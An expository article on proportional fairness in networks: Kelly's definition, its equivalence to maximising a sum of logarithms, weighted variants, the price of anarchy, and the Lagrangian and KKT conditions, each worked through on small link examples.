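# Proportional fairness: the allocation that maximises logarithmic utilities in networks, and its use as the standard for efficient sharing

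## What does it mean to share a network's capacity well?

Proportional fairness is a rule for dividing a network's capacity among its users. It selects the division that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' rates within that capacity, or a weighted sum if some users are to count for more than others. Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician, set out the rule for communication networks in 1997. Economists and computer scientists have since studied how close users come to the best division when each acts only in their own interest.

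Even a very small network needs a rule for dividing its capacity. Suppose two links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic per second, and three people use them. The long-route user sends data across both links. The two short-route users send data over one link each, one on the first and the other on the second. All three want as much capacity as they can get.

One natural answer is to carry as much traffic as possible. If the long-route user sends at rate $x_0$, each short-route user can send at rate $1-x_0$, and the total is

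$$x_0 + 2(1-x_0) = 2 - x_0.$$

Total traffic is largest at $x_0 = 0$. The short-route users then get a full unit each and the long-route user gets nothing, because every unit sent over the long route displaces two units of other people's traffic. Massoulié and Roberts (2000), in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic*, worked through the example for a row of $L$ links, where the total is $L-(L-1)x_0$. The effect grows with $L$, and with ten links, giving the long-route user a tenth of a unit takes a whole unit in total from the short-route users. Massoulié and Roberts considered it a serious drawback that maximising total traffic often leaves some users with a rate of zero.

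The obvious alternative is to give everyone an equal share of half a unit, which is also the "max–min fair" division. Total traffic then drops to 1.5. Proportional fairness falls between the two, giving a third of a unit to the long-route user and two thirds to each of the others.

None of these divisions wastes capacity. Johari (2004) noted in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation* that engineers often call a division efficient when it hands out everything available. Any value of $x_0$ between 0 and 1 is efficient by that definition, provided the short-route users take up what is left. Choosing among the values therefore requires some account of what the capacity is worth to the people who get it.

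### Links, routes and feasible allocations

The general model has a set of links, and each link $l$ has a capacity $C_l$, the most traffic that can cross it per second. A user's route is the set of links that their traffic crosses. An allocation, or rate vector, is the list $x$ of all users' rates. It is feasible if no rate is negative and no link carries more than its capacity.

A matrix $A$ records who uses what. It has a row for each link and a column for each user, with a 1 where the user's route includes the link and a 0 elsewhere. The capacity limits then fit into one line, $Ax \le C$. For the two-link network, with the long-route user in the first column,

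$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the two rows give $x_0 + x_1 \le 1$ and $x_0 + x_2 \le 1$. The feasible allocations fill a pyramid. Its square base contains the allocations with $x_0 = 0$, and its tip is $(1,0,0)$, where the long-route user has everything. Total traffic is greatest at one corner of the base, $(0,1,1)$.

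The model treats traffic as a fluid, although data travels in packets, and assumes a fixed set of users who always have something to send. Massoulié and Roberts accepted this second assumption only for short periods. Over longer periods, transfers begin and end at random, and the speed a user gets depends on these changes as much as on the sharing rule. The model therefore shows exactly how capacity is shared among a given set of users, but not what speeds customers can expect over time.

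### Utility and elastic traffic

Two years before Kelly's paper, the computer scientist Scott Shenker proposed judging a network only by how well it serves its users' applications, rather than by measures such as link utilisation or the number of dropped packets. In *Fundamental Design Issues for the Future Internet* (1995), he gave each user a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to the service that the user receives. The designer's goal is then to maximise the sum of these numbers, called the aggregate utility.

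Much depends on the shape of the utility function $U$. Shenker thought that an extra unit of capacity helps file transfer, email and similar uses a lot when the connection is slow and very little when it is already fast. The utility function for this kind of traffic, called *elastic*, is concave, meaning that its slope never increases. A traditional telephone call, by contrast, works at its required rate and fails below it, so its utility is near zero up to a threshold and flat afterwards. There was little evidence on the exact shape of these curves, and Shenker offered them as conjectures.

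Sharing a link is worthwhile when users' utilities are concave. If two identical users compete for a link of capacity 1, and each gets the concave utility $\sqrt{x}$ from a rate $x$, an even split gives a total utility of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$, against 1 if one user takes the whole link. If the utility is instead $x^2$, which is convex, the even split gives only 0.5, so it is better to shut one user out. Shenker extended the comparison to any number of identical users on a link. If utility is strictly concave, and zero at a rate of zero, aggregate utility keeps rising as more people join, so the network should admit everybody. For telephone calls, adding callers beyond some point lowers aggregate utility. Shenker thought this explained why Internet engineers, who built for data, had never wanted to turn users away, while telephone engineers had always been ready to.

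Most of the theory that followed is about elastic traffic. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, make the standard assumptions for a single link: each $U_r$ is concave, strictly increasing and has a continuous derivative, and its units are money, so that $U_r(x_r)$ is what the rate $x_r$ is worth to user $r$. For a whole network the problem is

$$\text{maximise } \sum_r U_r(x_r) \quad \text{subject to } Ax \le C,\; x \ge 0.$$

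A solution to this problem is called a social optimum. One always exists when the utilities are continuous, and it is unique if they are strictly concave. Concavity also makes the problem easy to solve. Because the feasible region is convex, any allocation that no small feasible change can improve is a social optimum.

With $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$ for all three people in the two-link network, the optimum gives the long-route user a fifth of a unit.

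| Long-route user | Each short-route user | Total traffic | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1/5 | 4/5 | 1.8 | 2.24 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Maximising total traffic is the special case $U(x)=x$, where an extra unit is worth the same to someone who has plenty as to someone who has none. The long-route user gets zero because of this rather implausible assumption about what people want.

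Adding up utilities assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Measuring utilities in money makes the sum well defined, but, as Johari pointed out, people on different incomes value a dollar differently.

### What the operator does not know

The operator of a real network cannot simply solve this problem, because the operator does not know the functions $U_r$. The gap matters a great deal even in the small example. Suppose that a unit of capacity is worth 1 to each short-route user and $a$ to the long-route user. Aggregate utility is then

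$$a x_0 + 2(1-x_0) = 2 + (a-2)x_0.$$

The long-route user should get nothing if $a$ is below 2 and everything if $a$ is above 2. An operator who cannot observe $a$ therefore cannot tell which allocation is right.

Asking users how much they value capacity does not solve the problem either. A long-route user for whom a unit is worth 1 can report 3 and get both links, which reduces aggregate utility from 2 to 1. The short-route users have the same reason to exaggerate. Any workable scheme has to elicit information that only the users have, even though they act selfishly.

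Kelly's 1997 paper *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic*, published in the *European Transactions on Telecommunications*, proposed such a scheme for ATM (asynchronous transfer mode) networks. The telephone industry had designed ATM with voice calls in mind but was by then planning to carry data on it, so it had to work out how to charge for traffic whose rate could rise and fall.

Under Kelly's scheme, each user chooses how much to pay per unit of time, called the user's *willingness to pay*. The network sets a price for each link, and the user receives a rate equal to this payment divided by the total price of the links on the route. On a single link, each user pays their bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to their share of the total bids. This is called the Kelly mechanism, or proportional allocation mechanism. (It is unrelated to the Kelly criterion, John Kelly's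 rule for sizing bets, which also involves maximising a logarithm.) Frank Kelly proved that, under certain assumptions about how users behave, their separate choices lead to the social optimum even though the operator never learns their utility functions.

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that when senders adjust their rates by simple rules, similar to those already used on the Internet, the rates settle at an optimum that meets a proportional fairness criterion. By 2008 the field that grew from this work was called network utility maximisation. Yi and Chiang (2008), in *Stochastic network utility maximisation*, list among the field's early successes the finding that TCP, the Internet's standard congestion control, in effect solves a network utility maximisation problem, and that each variant of TCP corresponds to a different utility function.

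### Price takers, Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy

Kelly's theorem assumes that every user is a *price taker*, someone who treats the price as fixed when deciding what to pay. This is reasonable when thousands of people share a link and no single bid makes much difference. Johari observed that it is much less reasonable when the bidders are a few large service providers. A bidder that large can work out that lowering its bid will lower the price. Such a user is *price-anticipating*, and sharing the link becomes a game, in which each player's result depends on what the others do.

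The usual prediction for a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the group. Johari's thesis has an example with two bidders on one link of capacity 1. If a unit of capacity is worth 2 to the first bidder and 1 to the second, the social optimum gives the whole link to the first, for an aggregate utility of 2.

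If both bidders are price takers, the keener one offers 2, the other offers nothing, and the price is 2 per unit. At that price, the keener bidder cannot do better by bidding a different amount, and the other would lose money on any capacity it bought.

When bidders anticipate their effect on the price, the one who values capacity more sees that a lower bid reduces the price of everything it buys, and the lower price draws in the other bidder. At the only Nash equilibrium, they bid 4/9 and 2/9 and receive two thirds and one third of the link. Aggregate utility is $2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{3}$, one sixth below the maximum of 2. Both bidders still prefer this outcome to the price-taking one, where they paid as much as the capacity was worth to them. The link's owner loses, with revenue falling from 2 to 2/3.

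The *price of anarchy* measures such losses by comparing the social optimum with the worst Nash equilibrium of the game. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the idea in a 1999 conference paper. In the later journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), they explain why they use the worst equilibrium. Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which assumes that somebody steers the players towards it.

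Even with two players, some equilibria are less efficient than others. Suppose two people each have one unit of traffic and must each pick one of two identical links. If they pick different links, neither gains by switching, and the busier link carries one unit, which is the best possible. It is also an equilibrium for each to toss a coin, since neither link is better on average when the other person chooses at random. But half the time they pick the same link, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the price of anarchy for two identical links is 3/2, however many people share them.

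They were measuring a cost, so they divided the equilibrium value by the optimum. For a benefit such as aggregate utility, the optimum is divided by the equilibrium value, so the price of anarchy is again at least 1; in the bidding example it is 6/5. Many authors quote the inverse, as Johari and Tsitsiklis do in their main theorem on the Kelly mechanism. Under that theorem, price-anticipating users are guaranteed at least 3/4 of the best possible aggregate utility.

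## What is proportional fairness, and why is it called proportional?

In his 1997 paper, Kelly defined a proportionally fair allocation by comparing it with every other way of sharing the same network. An allocation $x$ with positive rates is proportionally fair if it is feasible and if, for every feasible allocation $y$,

$$\sum_r \frac{y_r - x_r}{x_r} \le 0.$$

Each term in the sum is one user's percentage change in rate in moving from $x$ to $y$. The allocation is called proportional because each gain or loss is measured relative to the user's starting rate. An allocation fails the test if some feasible move would produce total percentage gains greater than the total percentage losses.

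Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1 at rates 0.8 and 0.2. Moving 0.1 from the first user to the second changes the rates to 0.7 and 0.3. The first user loses 12.5% and the second gains 50%. These changes sum to +37.5%, so $(0.8, 0.2)$ is not proportionally fair.

In the two-link network of the previous section, the proportionally fair allocation gives a third of a unit to the long-route user and two thirds to each short-route user. Moving from there to equal halves gives the long-route user 50% more and each of the others 25% less, so the percentage changes sum to zero. Starting from equal halves, however, taking 0.1 from the long-route user frees 0.1 for each of the others. The changes are then −20%, +20% and +20%, which sum to +20%, so the even split is not proportionally fair.

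The long-route user gets less capacity as the route gets longer. Le Boudec's (2021) tutorial, *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, gives the example of four links in a row, with one user whose route crosses all four and one short-route user on each link. The long-route user gets a fifth of a link's capacity, and each short-route user gets four fifths.

Because $(y_r - x_r)/x_r = y_r/x_r - 1$, the definition is the same as requiring that the ratios $y_r/x_r$ average at most 1. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025), which applies the idea to spending on shared goods, describes the condition as a limit on the multiplicative gain from moving to any other allocation. The largest possible average ratio therefore measures how far an allocation falls short. On the single link, the average never exceeds 1 if the users start with half each,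 but from $(0.8, 0.2)$ it can reach 2.5, when the user with the smaller share takes the whole link.

### Why the sum may be exactly zero

Now start the two users of the single link at half each and move to $(0.6, 0.4)$. One user gains 20% and the other loses 20%, so the sum is exactly zero. The same happens for every other way of filling the link, because

$$\frac{y_1 - 0.5}{0.5} + \frac{y_2 - 0.5}{0.5} = 2(y_1 + y_2) - 2,$$

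which is zero when $y_1 + y_2 = 1$ and negative when some capacity lies idle. The even split therefore passes the test, but only because the definition allows zero.

If the inequality were strict, no allocation of this link would be proportionally fair. An uneven split fails because a small transfer to the poorer user makes the sum of proportional changes positive, and the even split would fail because any transfer makes that sum zero. Kelly's 1997 paper printed the strict inequality, and he later corrected it.

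Some descriptions of the rule still say "negative" where they should say "zero or negative", often beside a correct formula. Crowcroft and Oechslin (1998), in *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP*, require a negative sum in their introduction but a sum that is "zero or negative" in their annex. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) has the word "negative" directly above a formula with $\le 0$.

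The strict version does work for some networks. If each of two users has a private link, both should fill it, and any other allocation leaves at least one of them worse off and neither better off. It also works when the boundary of the feasible region curves outwards, so that each extra unit of rate given to one user takes more from another than the last unit did. Massoulié (2007), in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness*, notes that wireless networks, where transmissions interfere with one another, can have feasible regions whose boundaries are not flat. But in the basic model of shared wired links, the boundary consists of flat pieces, so ties are normal.

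### The same rule as a sum of logarithms

The sum of percentage changes can be positive for both a move and its reverse, so it does not by itself rank allocations. On the single link, moving from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$ cuts one user's rate by 75% and raises the other's by 300%, for a sum of +225%. Moving back also gives +225%, because each percentage uses the old rate as its base. The definition picks out the one allocation from which no move has a positive sum.

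The logarithm supplies the missing ranking. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so a small change $\delta x$ adds about $\delta x/x$ to the logarithm. A 1% rise adds about 0.01 whether the rate is large or small. If $J(x) = \sum_r \log x_r$, then a small change in the whole allocation changes $J$ by about

$$\sum_r \frac{\delta x_r}{x_r},$$

which is the sum of the percentage changes. Moving a hundredth of a unit from the richer user to the poorer, starting at $(0.8, 0.2)$, gives percentage changes of −1.25% and +5%. They sum to 0.0375, and $J$ rises by 0.036.

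For large changes the two measures come apart. Doubling a rate is a change of +100% but adds only 0.69 to the logarithm, and halving it is a change of −50% but takes off the same 0.69. This is why $J$ is identical at $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ although the percentages favour a move in both directions. The gap always goes the same way. Since the logarithm is concave, its graph lies below its tangent at 1, so $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = y_r/x_r$ and adding over the users gives

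$$J(y) - J(x) \le \sum_r \frac{y_r - x_r}{x_r}.$$

One half of the equivalence follows at once. If $x$ is proportionally fair, the right-hand side is at most zero for every feasible $y$, so no feasible allocation has a higher $J$. (If $y$ gives somebody a rate of zero, $J(y)$ is minus infinity, and $x$ beats it anyway.)

For the other half, suppose that $x$ maximises $J$ but that the percentage changes in moving to some feasible $y$ have a positive sum $S$. The feasible region is convex, so moving a small fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$ gives another feasible allocation. Every user's percentage change is multiplied by $t$, so the sum becomes $tS$. For small enough $t$, the change in $J$ is close to $tS$, which is positive, so $J$ rises. This contradicts the assumption that $x$ maximises $J$, so there is no such $y$, and $x$ is proportionally fair.

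The second half requires the points between $x$ and $y$ to be feasible. If the resource were indivisible and the two users could only have $(0.8, 0.2)$ or $(0.2, 0.8)$, both allocations would maximise $J$, but neither would be proportionally fair, because switching from either one to the other gives proportional changes that sum to +225%.

For a network with divisible capacity, the optimum always exists and is unique. Le Boudec proves existence from the fact that $J$ is continuous, if $\log 0$ counts as minus infinity, on a feasible region that is closed and bounded. Some feasible allocation gives everybody a positive rate, so the maximum is finite and the allocation that reaches it leaves nobody at zero. The optimum is unique because the tangent inequality is strict whenever $y_r \ne x_r$, so $J(y)$ is strictly lower than $J(x)$ if $y$ differs from the proportionally fair $x$ in even one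 rate. Maximising total traffic does not always give a unique allocation, since every allocation that fills the single link has a total of 1.

Maximising $J$ is usually the easier way to find the allocation. In a row of $L$ links of capacity 1, each short-route user should take whatever the long-route user leaves, so the problem is to maximise

$$\log x_0 + L \log(1 - x_0).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/x_0 = L/(1-x_0)$, so $x_0 = 1/(L+1)$. With two links $x_0$ is a third, with four it is a fifth, and with ten it is an eleventh.

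A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the same allocation maximises the product of the users' rates. On the single link, the product is 0.16 at $(0.8, 0.2)$, 0.21 at $(0.7, 0.3)$ and 0.25 at the even split. Economists call the product of people's utilities the Nash welfare.

### Weights

Some users may deserve to count for more than others, perhaps because they pay more or because a single connection serves a whole office. Weighted proportional fairness gives each user a positive weight $w_r$ and multiplies the percentage changes by it:

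$$\sum_r w_r \frac{y_r - x_r}{x_r} \le 0 \quad \text{for every feasible } y.$$

The proof above carries over with $w_r$ in front of every term, so the allocation that meets this condition is the one that maximises $\sum_r w_r \log x_r$. Chiang (2005), in the lecture slides *Network Utility Maximization*, calls such an allocation proportionally fair "per unit charge", because the weights in Kelly's scheme are what people pay. *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities* (2025), a study of markets for network resources, instead uses buyers' budgets as the weights, and percentage changes in their utilities instead of their rates.

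On one link, users' shares are proportional to their weights. If $W$ is the sum of the weights and $C$ the capacity, the allocation is $x_r = C w_r / W$. To check it, substitute it into the condition:

$$\sum_r w_r \frac{y_r}{x_r} - \sum_r w_r = \frac{W}{C} \sum_r y_r - W,$$

which is at most zero because the rates $y_r$ cannot add up to more than $C$. With weights of 3 and 1 the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A transfer of 0.05 to the lighter user is a gain of 20% for one person and a loss of about 6.7% for the other, and tripling the loss makes the two cancel.

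A user of weight 3 is in effect three users of weight 1. Suppose that three people of weight 1 share a route and have a combined rate of $x$. An equal split is best for the sum of their logarithms, which is then

$$3\log\frac{x}{3} = 3 \log x - 3\log 3.$$

The last term is a constant, so the three people together get the same $x$ as one user with weight 3. The rule therefore treats users evenly in their rate per unit of weight, which in the example is 0.25 for both users. Massoulié writes the unweighted problem in this form, multiplying the logarithm of each route's combined rate by the number of people on the route. If a second person joins the long route in the two-link network, that route's weight becomes 2. The two long-route users then get half a unit together, or a quarter each, and each short-route user gets a half.

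Crowcroft and Oechslin built this idea into TCP, which raises a connection's rate gradually and halves it when a packet is lost. Their version, MulTCP, has a setting $N$ and tries to behave like $N$ ordinary connections. It speeds up $N$ times as fast and, after a loss, halves only one $N$th of the amount it may have in transit. In simulations where a MulTCP connection shared a bottleneck with 20 ordinary ones, it got about $N$ times the throughput of a single ordinary connection for $N$ between 1 and 2. For larger $N$, it never got more than 2.5 times as much with three of the four versions of TCP tested, because a burst of losses that would stall one of $N$ separate connections stalls the whole MulTCP connection. With the fourth version, whose receivers report which packets arrived, the gain stayed roughly proportional to $N$ up to about $N = 10$.

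The equivalence also gives users a reason to claim more weight if weights are free. Two people with one connection each get half a link apiece, but if one of them opens three connections, that person gets three quarters. Crowcroft and Oechslin therefore proposed to bill users by weight and time and to check for connections that behaved more aggressively than declared.

Users with equal weights can get different rates in a network. The long-route user gets only a third of a unit, but occupies that much on each of two links, so it takes up two thirds of a unit of capacity in total, the same as each short-route user. In a row of $L$ links, every user likewise takes up $L/(L+1)$ in total. When some links are more crowded than others, capacity on each link has to be valued at its shadow price, the amount that a little extra capacity there would add to the optimum. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and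 stability of end-to-end congestion control*, showed that, with capacity valued this way, weights are proportional to the shares of scarce resources that users obtain. He pointed out that this interpretation is lost if another power function replaces the logarithm.

### Changing the units

Percentage changes do not depend on units. A rise from 2 to 3 megabits per second is 50%, as is the same rise written as 2,000 to 3,000 kilobits per second. If the network records one user's rate in units that make the number $c$ times as large, that user's term in the objective becomes $\log(c x_r) = \log c + \log x_r$. This adds a constant to the objective, so the same allocation still maximises it.

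The allocation that maximises the sum of the rates, by contrast, can depend on their units. On a single link, every allocation that uses the full capacity has the same total. But if one user's rate is recorded in kilobits and the other's in megabits, the highest total comes from giving the whole link to the user measured in kilobits.

A proportionally fair allocation stays the same when one user's rate is measured in different units, which matters when a quantity has no natural unit. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness*, studied computing jobs that consist of many small tasks, where a job's rate is the number of its tasks running at once. Suppose each of job A's tasks needs 1% of a machine and each of job B's needs 2%. Running as many tasks as possible means giving the whole machine to A, which can run 100 tasks to B's 50. If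 A's programmer then merges every four tasks into one, A can run only 25, and the machine goes to B although the work is the same. Proportional fairness gives each job half the machine in both cases.

Bonald and Roberts proved that only the logarithm has this property among rules that maximise a sum $\sum_i U(\varphi_i)$, where $\varphi_i$ is the number of job $i$'s tasks running and $U$ is the same strictly concave function for every job. By symmetry, two jobs with identical tasks get half the machine each. If units make no difference, the two jobs must still get half each when their tasks differ in size. Suppose each of the first job's tasks needs half the machine, so it runs one task, and each of the second's needs $1/(2x)$ of it, so it runs $x$ tasks. At the optimum, moving a small share of the machine from one job to the other must not increase the sum, which requires $U'(1) = x\,U'(x)$.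 This holds for every positive $x$, so $U'(x) = U'(1)/x$, and the only functions with that slope are logarithms, up to a multiple and an added constant.

The choice of zero point, unlike the choice of unit, affects the allocation. Suppose two people share a link with one unit of capacity, and one of them already has half a unit from another provider. Counting only what this link supplies, proportional fairness gives them half each. Counting each person's total, it maximises $\log x_1 + \log(x_2 + 0.5)$ and gives three quarters of the link to the person with no other connection. A percentage gain depends on the starting amount, and somebody has to decide what that amount includes. Bargaining theory, which offers a separate argument for the rule, takes the zero point to be what each person would have if they failed to agree.

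## How do we know that an allocation is the optimum?

Checking the definition of proportional fairness directly means comparing an allocation with infinitely many other feasible ones. With the right price on each link, we can instead show that an allocation is the optimum by verifying one equation for each user and making a check on each link.

Suppose the operator of a single link of capacity $C$ stops enforcing the limit and instead charges $\mu$ per unit of rate. The objective becomes a sum of separate terms, $w_r \log x_r - \mu x_r$ for each user $r$. Each term is largest where its slope, $w_r/x_r - \mu$, is zero, which gives $x_r = w_r/\mu$. If $W$ is the sum of the weights, total traffic is $W/\mu$. This equals the capacity when $\mu = W/C$, while a lower price would overload the link and a higher one would leave capacity idle. At $\mu = W/C$, each user has $Cw_r/W$, the proportionally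 fair share. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* compares the price to a knob that we turn until the constraint holds.

### One price for each link

A network needs a price $\mu_l$ for every link $l$. Write $(Ax)_l$ for the traffic on link $l$. Adding the charges to the objective gives a function that mathematicians call the Lagrangian:

$$L(x,\mu) = \sum_r w_r \log x_r + \sum_l \mu_l \big(C_l - (Ax)_l\big).$$

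Each unit of overload on link $l$ costs $\mu_l$, and each unit of idle capacity earns $\mu_l$. Grouping the terms by user gives

$$L(x,\mu) = \sum_r \big(w_r \log x_r - q_r x_r\big) + \sum_l \mu_l C_l,$$

where $q_r$ is the sum of the prices along user $r$'s route, or the route price for short. An allocation $x$ is the optimum exactly when some list of prices $\mu$ satisfies four conditions together with it.

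1. *Capacities hold:* $Ax \le C$. This is the original limit.
2. *No price is negative:* $\mu_l \ge 0$. A price measures what extra capacity adds to the best attainable objective, and extra capacity cannot do harm because the network can leave it idle.
3. *An unfilled link has price zero:* $\mu_l\,(C_l - (Ax)_l) = 0$. If a link already has room to spare, more room there is worth nothing.
4. *Each user's rate is the weight divided by the route price:* $x_r = w_r/q_r$. This is where the slope of the user's term in the Lagrangian is zero.

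These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The model also requires that no rate be negative, but this constraint needs no multiplier of its own because the logarithm already rules out a rate of zero.

### Why the conditions are sufficient and necessary

Suppose that $x$ and $\mu$ meet all four conditions, and let $y$ be any other feasible allocation. Condition 4 allows us to replace $w_r/x_r$ with $q_r$ in the weighted sum of percentage changes:

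$$\sum_r w_r \frac{y_r - x_r}{x_r} = \sum_r q_r (y_r - x_r) = \sum_l \mu_l \big((Ay)_l - (Ax)_l\big).$$

Links with a price of zero add nothing to the last sum. Every link with a positive price is full under $x$, and $y$ cannot load it beyond capacity, so its term is zero or negative. The sum is therefore at most zero, which is the condition that defines weighted proportional fairness. In effect, the percentage test compares the total charges for the two allocations at the current prices, and no feasible allocation can have a larger total than one that fills every link with a positive price.

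Showing that every optimum has such prices takes more work. Let $\varphi(C)$ be the best value of the objective when the capacities are $C$. This function is concave. If one allocation fits capacities $C$ and another fits $C'$, their average fits the average capacities, and its weighted sum of logarithms is at least the average of the other two. A concave graph lies on or below some flat plane that touches it at $C$. Take the prices $\mu_l$ to be the slopes of that plane, so that for all capacities $C'$,

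$$\varphi(C') \le \varphi(C) + \sum_l \mu_l (C'_l - C_l).$$

More capacity never lowers $\varphi$, so no slope is negative, and condition 2 holds. Now take any list of positive rates $x$, feasible or not. It fits a network whose capacities equal the traffic it creates, so its objective is at most $\varphi(Ax)$. Setting $C' = Ax$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_r w_r \log x_r + \sum_l \mu_l \big(C_l - (Ax)_l\big) \le \varphi(C).$$

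The left-hand side is the Lagrangian. At the optimum, the sum of logarithms equals $\varphi(C)$, so the sum over links cannot be positive. None of its terms is negative, so each is zero, which is condition 3. The Lagrangian therefore reaches its maximum at the optimum, where its slope in each user's rate must be zero, which gives condition 4.

*Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* outlines this proof and gives a small example of why convexity matters. The problem is to maximise $x$ subject to $\sqrt{x} = 2$. The answer is 4, but no price on the constraint leads to it, because $x + \lambda(2 - \sqrt{x})$ grows without limit for every $\lambda$. If we write the same constraint as $x^2 = 16$, a price of 1/8 gives the right answer. Link capacities limit sums of rates, so in a network with divisible traffic the prices always exist.

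### The two-link network by hand

We can quickly rule out a wrong allocation by checking the conditions. In the two-link network with weights of 1, an even split gives each user half a unit. The short-route users would have that rate only if each link had a price of 2. The long-route user would then face a route price of 4 and should have a quarter of a unit, not half, so the even split is not the optimum.

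To find the optimum, start from condition 4:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{\mu_1 + \mu_2}, \qquad x_1 = \frac{1}{\mu_1}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{1}{\mu_2}.$$

Neither price can be zero, because the short-route user on that link would then take an infinite rate. Both links are therefore full, which makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to $1 - x_0$ and the two prices equal to each other. Calling the common price $\mu$, a full link requires

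$$\frac{1}{2\mu} + \frac{1}{\mu} = 1,$$

so $\mu = 1.5$ and the rates are $(1/3, 2/3, 2/3)$.

If we add a third link of capacity 1 to the long route, with nobody else on it, the long-route user sends only 1/3 of a unit through it, so its price is zero and nothing else changes. If the third link's capacity is exactly 1/3, the link is full, but its price is still zero and the first two prices still add up to 3. A link with spare capacity always has a price of zero, and this example shows that a full link can too.

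Unequal capacities take a little more algebra. In an exercise from the problem set *E2 221 Homework-06* (2024), one link has twice the capacity of the other. Let the first link carry 1 unit and the second 2. Both are again full, so $x_1 = 1 - x_0$ and $x_2 = 2 - x_0$, and condition 4 for the long-route user becomes

$$\frac{1}{x_0} = \frac{1}{1 - x_0} + \frac{1}{2 - x_0}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3x_0^2 - 6x_0 + 2 = 0.$$

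The solutions are $1 \pm 1/\sqrt{3}$, and only the smaller one fits on the first link.

| | Capacities 1 and 1 | Capacities 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-route user's rate | 0.333 | 0.423 |
| Short-route user's rate, first link | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Short-route user's rate, second link | 0.667 | 1.577 |
| Price of first link | 1.5 | 1.732 |
| Price of second link | 1.5 | 0.634 |
| Long-route price | 3 | 2.366 |

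The extra unit of capacity on the second link lowers the price of the long route, so the long-route user wants more capacity on both links. The first link is already full, so its price rises and its short-route user gets less than before.

### A row of any length

In a row of $L$ links of capacity 1, with one short-route user on each link and one long-route user crossing them all, the long-route user gets $1/(L+1)$ and each of the others gets $L/(L+1)$. By condition 4, every link then has a price of $(L+1)/L$, as in the lecture notes *Resource allocation in networks*. With ten links, each link's price is 1.1, and the price of the long route is the sum of all ten, which is 11.

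Massoulié and Roberts allowed any number of people on each route. Say that $n_0$ people use the long route and $n_l$ people use link $l$ alone. Everyone on the same route faces the same route price and so has the same rate; let $\gamma$ be the rate of each long-route user. The short-route users on link $l$ divide the remaining $1 - n_0\gamma$ among themselves, so the price there is $n_l/(1 - n_0\gamma)$. These prices must add up to $1/\gamma$, which gives

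$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n_0 + n_1 + \dots + n_L}.$$

A long-route user's rate therefore depends on the total number of users, not on which routes they use. With one person on the long route of a two-link network and four on the short routes, the long-route user gets a fifth of a unit whether the four split two and two or three and one. The link prices are 2.5 each in the first case and 3.75 and 1.25 in the second. They add up to 5 in both cases.

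### What the prices measure

Multiplying condition 4 by $q_r$ gives $q_r x_r = w_r$, so each user pays an amount equal to its weight. In the two-link network with equal capacities, the long-route user buys a third of a unit at a price of 3 per unit, and each short-route user buys two thirds at 1.5, so each pays 1. The long-route user gets less for the same money because it pays on both congested links.

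Total payments therefore equal the sum of the weights. They also equal $\sum_l \mu_l C_l$, because any link with a positive price is fully used. With capacities of 1 and 2, payments for the two links are 1.732 and 1.268, which add up to 3. If every weight doubles, every price doubles too and the rates stay the same. If only one user's weight doubles, that user's rate less than doubles, because the price rises. A user who shares a link equally with one other goes from 1/2 to 2/3 of the link, while a user who shares it with 99 others goes from 1/100 to 2/101. As Massoulié and Roberts pointed out, rates grow roughly in proportion to weights only when many users share the link and each has a small part of it.

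The prices are also the slopes of $\varphi$, so they are the links' shadow prices. In the network with capacities of 1 and 2, adding 0.1 to the second link's capacity raises the sum of logarithms by 0.062, compared with the 0.063 predicted from its price. Adding 0.1 to the first link's capacity raises the sum by 0.164, compared with a predicted 0.173. The predictions are slightly too high because a link's price falls as its capacity grows.

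Reading a link's price as the value of extra capacity needs care when more than one set of prices satisfies the conditions. Suppose one user of weight 1 has a route across two links of capacity 1, with no other traffic. The user's rate is 1, and the conditions require only that the two prices add up to 1, so they could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0. Adding capacity to one link gains nothing because the other link still limits the rate, while removing a little capacity from either link lowers utility by about 1 per unit removed. *Optimization Flow Control* (Low and Lapsley, 1999) notes that the optimal rates are unique but the link prices may not be, since only the sum of prices along each route matters. The link prices are unique if no row of the matrix $A$ is a linear combination of the other rows.

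### The dual problem

Prices can also show how far an allocation is from the optimum. Take any list of non-negative prices, right or wrong. For a feasible allocation, the Lagrangian equals the objective plus terms that are zero or positive. The largest value of the Lagrangian over all rates is therefore at least as high as the best feasible objective. Putting $x_r = w_r/q_r$ into the Lagrangian gives this upper bound explicitly:

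$$g(\mu) = \sum_r w_r \log\frac{w_r}{q_r} - \sum_r w_r + \sum_l \mu_l C_l.$$

The dual problem is to choose the prices that make this bound as low as possible. Without the constants, and with the sign reversed, it is

$$\text{maximise } \sum_r w_r \log q_r - \sum_l \mu_l C_l \quad \text{subject to } \mu \ge 0.$$

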